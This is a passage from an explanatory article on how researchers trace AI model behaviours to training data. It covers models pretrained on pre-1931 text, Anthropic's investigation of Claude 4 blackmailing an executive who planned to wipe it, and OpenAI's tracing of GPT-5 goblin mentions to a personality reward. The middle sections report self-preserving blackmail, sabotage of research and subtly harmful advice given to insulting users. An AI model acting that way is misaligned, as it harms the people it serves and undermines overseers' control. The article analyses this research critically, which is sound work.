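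Swapping instruction data can show whether a bias comes from the base model or from fine-tuning, but it can't identify the documents responsible or separate the effect of the corpus from that of the model's design. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same design on different corpora, but Itzhak and colleagues rejected it as too expensive.

### Models that have never read about modern AI

A keyword filter will always miss some discussion of AI, so using only text from before modern AI existed is more thorough. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web pages. Nearly all current models learned from the web, either directly or through text that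 other models wrote. Levine and colleagues hope that comparing models with such different training data will show which habits come from human language in general and which come from the web.

Suppose talkie, which was trained on old text, and its modern twin received the same post-training. If both flattered their users, chatbot transcripts and articles about AI could not be necessary for flattery, because talkie's corpus contains neither. If only the modern twin flattered users, the difference in corpora would be the cause, but the comparison would not show which part of the modern corpus mattered, because the two corpora have almost nothing in common. Even the old text describes artificial beings, since it includes *Frankenstein* and the early plays and stories about robots.

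In practice, some modern text gets in. Old books can carry modern introductions or the wrong date, and talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. One way to detect such leaks is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / (length in bytes)

A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ scores 1 bit per byte, and a less probable description of the same length scores higher. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a similar measure on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For models trained on historical text, scores were higher for events after their cutoff dates, whereas a modern Llama model's scores were about the same for every period. This shows the cutoffs mostly worked, but a corpus could pass the test and still contain a few modern documents.

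Post-training is a more serious source of leaks into an assistant's manner. Levine and colleagues began post-training talkie with old etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour more modern. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites. If the finished talkie flattered someone, the habit could have come from Claude.

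Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and were stricter about its fine-tuning data. Answers could use only words from the historical passage they were based on, plus common function words such as "the". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose the best examples, so the data may still slightly reflect modern preferences. This approach would be a better starting point for testing whether a model needs modern text to learn an assistant's manner.

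These models are also weaker than modern ones, which makes their traits harder to compare. A weak model may fail to flatter someone only because it misunderstood the request. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 56% for talkie and 77% for a modern Qwen model with only 4 billion weights.

Most tests of historical models so far have measured knowledge and ability. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. It has the model talkie complete 12 statements, adapted from long-running opinion surveys, with a moral verdict and a reason, and asks people to predict its answers. But the study tests how well people predict those answers, so its results provide little evidence of which texts produced talkie's moral views.

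### What such experiments cost

A full training run in the experiment on AI documents took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100-class chip time, or about $35,000 per model at $1.75 an hour. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 50 times as many weights, trained on 20 times as much text, would therefore cost about 1,000 times as much, or $35 million per run at the same hourly price. Testing one suspected source would take at least two runs, and more to rule out chance.

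Researchers can save money by using smaller models. The 2025 study *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million weights that cost about $1,440 to train on books from 1880 to 1914. It imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but its writing was less coherent. A model like this might be good enough for studying tone, but not for studying a trait that depends on understanding a difficult situation.

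Adding the documents at the end of training takes even less compute, because many versions can share one base model, but it can give the wrong answer. An investigator who tested documents about misaligned AI only in the final billion tokens would have concluded that they make a finished assistant worse, but the model trained on them throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one.

Artificial data make it practical to vary the whole corpus. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment on four small models that learned simple tasks with two variants of behaviour. The second variant made up 32.5% to 100% of the pretraining data, depending on the model. Later training taught the models the first variant, and a final round on a narrow task pushed them back towards the second. The shift from this final round spread further to other tasks in models that had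 seen more of the second variant in pretraining. When the narrow task was difficult, the shift on other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 times the shift on the narrow task.

This seems to conflict with the finding that no corpus consistently protected the 6.9-billion-weight models against bad advice. There may have been too few added documents, since they made up only 1% of those models' training text. Or the artificial tasks may leave out something important about language. Repeating the artificial experiment with real text would settle the question, but the researchers consider it too expensive to do at the scale needed for reliable statistics.

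## How two developers traced unwanted behaviours to their sources

A developer can read its model's training data and reward scores, test copies of the model saved at any stage of training, and retrain it. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of using this access to explain an unwanted behaviour. Anthropic investigated blackmail by its Claude 4 models, and OpenAI investigated its GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins. Mentioning goblins is much less serious than blackmail, but OpenAI's explanation has better support.

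### Blackmail in Claude 4

The blackmail happened in a test introduced by Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*. In the test, a model manages a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The study reports that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals and knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs. The rate was also 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

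Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this kind of behaviour.
2. Claude had generalised badly from other post-training, such as the training that builds its abilities.
3. The safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary conversations in which Claude used no tools, so when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

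They now think the gap in safety training is largely responsible, partly because of how a model behaved during training. If the safety rewards encouraged blackmail, more of that training should produce more of it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, describes a scaled-down run on a smaller model in which misbehaviour instead fell slightly and then levelled off. This is good evidence against the first hypothesis but weaker evidence against the second, because the run focused on safety data and left out much of the training that the second hypothesis blames.

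Other research suggests that the second hypothesis was worth testing directly. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on machine-written transcripts of an assistant using tools. The model then leaked information more often in tests from the same family as Anthropic's, and filtering the transcripts before training made little difference. Blackmail rates, however, were below 3%.

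The baseline model in Anthropic's later experiments provides stronger support for a pretraining origin. This was a base model fine-tuned only lightly on general chat transcripts, with no reinforcement learning of its own, and it already chose blackmail about 65% of the time. The transcripts came from one of Anthropic's production training runs, so they could have passed on some habits from post-training. But ordinary conversations seem unlikely to have taught the model to blackmail people.

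### Changing the AI's name

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, which they used instead of the blackmail scenario. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and chose the other names at random. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

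They suggest that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character of Claude. Under another name, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the behaviour it predicts for an AI in such a story. This explanation fits the persona selection model.

The test shows that some of the model's restraint depends on the name, but it doesn't show where the misbehaviour comes from. Suppose that training on difficult tasks had taught the model to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that safety training had suppressed this only when the model was called Claude. Changing the name would then have the same effect, even though the ruthlessness came from post-training. Running the renamed scenarios on the lightly fine-tuned base model would help. If that model misbehaved about as often as Sonnet 4 did under other names, post-training would explain little of Sonnet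 4's misbehaviour under those names.

### Training on better stories

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to change what the model expects of AI systems in general. They used a base model to write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The prompt contained the constitution, then a note that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI, then a title for the base model to continue from. The stories were clearly fictional, and the prompt didn't ask for blackmail or anything else from the tests.

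The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the transcripts.

They had more success with a larger and more varied set of texts, using synthetic document training (further training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents). The texts included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. A set of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A set with more emphasis on stories about good AI lowered it from 65% to 19%.

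In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories in which the main character shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding the stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the other documents alone. They don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

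To test whether the gains would last, the researchers applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. This supports the third hypothesis because it shows that what a model learns from documents can still affect its behaviour after later training.

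This was a gentle test, however, because the researchers had picked the training tasks most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning that rewards breaking the rules is a harder test. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that teaching a model a constitution at best slowed its learning of such behaviour. Even harmless training can weaken the effects of alignment training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that two public, alignment-trained versions of a Qwen model moved back towards the original model's rate of misbehaviour after further training on unrelated, harmless data. The version that had also trained on documents about its values resisted this better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on how long such effects last as mixed.

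### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. They don't report searching the corpus for such stories, calculating any document's influence on the blackmail, or retraining a model without science fiction. Their evidence for this explanation is therefore mainly the success of the new stories.

But a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The most efficient remedy in the same research was training on conversations in which Claude thoughtfully advises users about ethical dilemmas. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22% to about 1%. This doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because its training data contained too little advice of this kind.

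The stories' success is weak evidence that fiction in particular was the source. Suppose that good stories would help with probability 0.9 if the source was fiction about evil AI, and 0.8 if it was some other text from pretraining. By Bayes' rule, their success then multiplies the odds in favour of fiction by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critique on LessWrong, makes a similar objection. Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. In the discussion, the critic offers two other explanations. The model may have read many stories in which one person blackmails another, and taken on the role of the disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail. The second explanation is hard to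 reconcile with the 65% blackmail rate before any reinforcement learning, but the first fits all of Anthropic's results.

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) makes the disgruntled employee a more plausible source. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by starting to give subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with insults. The assistant also picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled it, and a capable office worker who handles the boss's email fairly closely resembles the AI in the blackmail test.

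One defender of Anthropic replied that the story experiment is useful evidence, though not conclusive, because it shows that expectations from pretraining still affect behaviour after standard post-training. That reading is fair, but while the experiment supports pretraining over post-training as the source of the behaviour, it doesn't help decide between science fiction and office thrillers. The commenter also suspected that the scenario itself caused much of the behaviour, because it includes details that only make sense if the AI uses them for blackmail.

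The size of the improvement doesn't show how much harm the bad stories did either. Tice and colleagues found that adding positive text about AI helped far more than removing existing text, so good stories can have a large effect even if the bad ones did little harm.

A better experiment would compare two sets of stories that differ only in whether the main character is an AI system or a person. If stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail and stories about well-behaved people did not, the blackmail would depend partly on what the model had learned about how AI systems behave. Showing that it learned this from science fiction would still require training a model without science fiction.

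Anthropic has traced another odd behaviour to particular documents in pretraining. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company that existed only in a published experiment on AI deception. In its system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' safety tests, Anthropic attributes this to about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment that had ended up in the pretraining data. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fictional setting, and the model had learned to invent the missing information. An invented company name points to its source almost as clearly as the random numbers a news site might plant in its articles. Blackmail doesn't point to a single source, because it appears in crime novels and news reports as well as in science fiction.

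### How the press reported it

Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This claim is stronger than the one in the research, which gives science fiction only as the most likely source of the model's expectations.

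The Next Web went further and wrote that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, although the article later calls this explanation plausible and possibly incomplete. It also described the new training data as stories of AI characters in the same kinds of scenarios as the test. This makes the link between the problem and the remedy seem closer than it was. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) has a confident headline, but the article presents the explanation as Anthropic's view.

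The evidence shows only that text from pretraining probably contributed to the blackmail and that safety training at the time did too little to prevent it. A reasonable guess is that this text was stories about evil AI.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

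The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose hidden prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore

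(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly.

The habit could still have come from web text. Nerdy people online do talk about goblins, so the prompt could have brought out an association the model had already learned in pretraining. OpenAI needed to know whether later training had strengthened the habit.

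OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the answers were to the same tasks, differences in subject can't explain the higher scores. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, with goblins as a side effect, but training would have made goblins more common either way.

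The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower starting point without it.

Outside researchers have since shown that a habit can spread like this in open models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues taught small Qwen and Llama models four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. They trained each model under one of 15 prompts and then tested it under the others. Behaviours tended to spread further when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was closer to that of its default persona, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Models that learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did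 so under almost every other prompt, while those that learned it under some other prompts mostly did so only under the prompt used in training. However, these models learned from sample answers, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward.

OpenAI also found that the habit could pass from one model to the next when answers from reinforcement learning became fine-tuning examples. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to stop the model from mentioning them.

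The account still has gaps. OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have measured the reward's effect directly. It also doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from recycled answers. The model must have learned about goblins before any reward could favour them, so pretraining presumably supplied the association between goblins and playful, nerdy talk. The reward then made the model use the word much more often.

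### What an outsider would have concluded

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the public noticed the instruction in Codex before OpenAI explained it. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, another LessWrong post, describes an outsider's attempt to find the cause before that explanation. The author spent about an hour questioning five GPT-5 models through the service for developers. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In 50 conversations about fantasy and adventure without the Codex instructions, goblins came up only twice. The author took these results as evidence against a cause in post-training, and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out.

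The test was poorly targeted because the habit was to use creatures as metaphors in ordinary explanations, and it had been strongest in a setting that OpenAI had already withdrawn. The samples were also small. If 1% of answers contain a goblin, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

Several commenters suggested that the habit came from old text. Engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome that collects what the user types. An investigator who searched a stand-in corpus would have found many similar passages, and a feature for mischievous creatures would probably have responded strongly to them. These results would have seemed to confirm that the habit came from hacker culture on the web, although the important change had happened during post-training.

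An outsider could have come closer to finding the source of the habit by comparing personalities and model versions. Asking every ChatGPT personality the same few hundred questions would probably have shown that Nerdy behaved differently. Giving the Nerdy prompt to both an older and a newer model would then have shown whether training had strengthened the habit.

### Comparing the investigations

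The table lists the main steps of both investigations and how far an outsider could repeat them.

| Step | What the developer used | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the AI in a scenario | The model's outputs | Repeat it on any available model |
| Following misbehaviour during safety training | Saved copies of the model and the training tasks | Try something similar with an open model |
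| Training on stories and constitutional documents | The base model | Repeat it on an open base model |
| Counting goblins in each ChatGPT personality | Records of real conversations | Ask each available personality the same questions |
| Comparing reward scores for similar answers | The reward and the scored answers | Nothing equivalent |
| Following goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt | Outputs from throughout training | Compare released versions under the same prompts |
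| Searching the fine-tuning data | The data | Search only data that the developer has published |

OpenAI's explanation is stronger than Anthropic's, largely because OpenAI observed the suspected cause operating. It could examine the reward, the answers the reward favoured, the rise in mentions of goblins during training, and the recycled answers in the next model's data. Anthropic showed that changing a model's expectations of AI changes its behaviour, but published no observation of science fiction producing those expectations.

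OpenAI also had an easier problem, because it could count a rare word without a judge model, and one reward is much easier to examine than trillions of tokens of pretraining text. The steps that made its case convincing depend on private rewards and training data, so outsiders can't repeat them.

Anthropic's main experiments are easier to reproduce. The code for the blackmail test is public, so outside researchers could train one copy of an open base model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and another on matched stories about well-behaved people, then measure how often each copy resorts to blackmail. They would need a model capable enough to handle the scenario, and the result would apply directly only to that model. Still, this experiment would test the role of stories about AI more directly than Anthropic's published experiments do.
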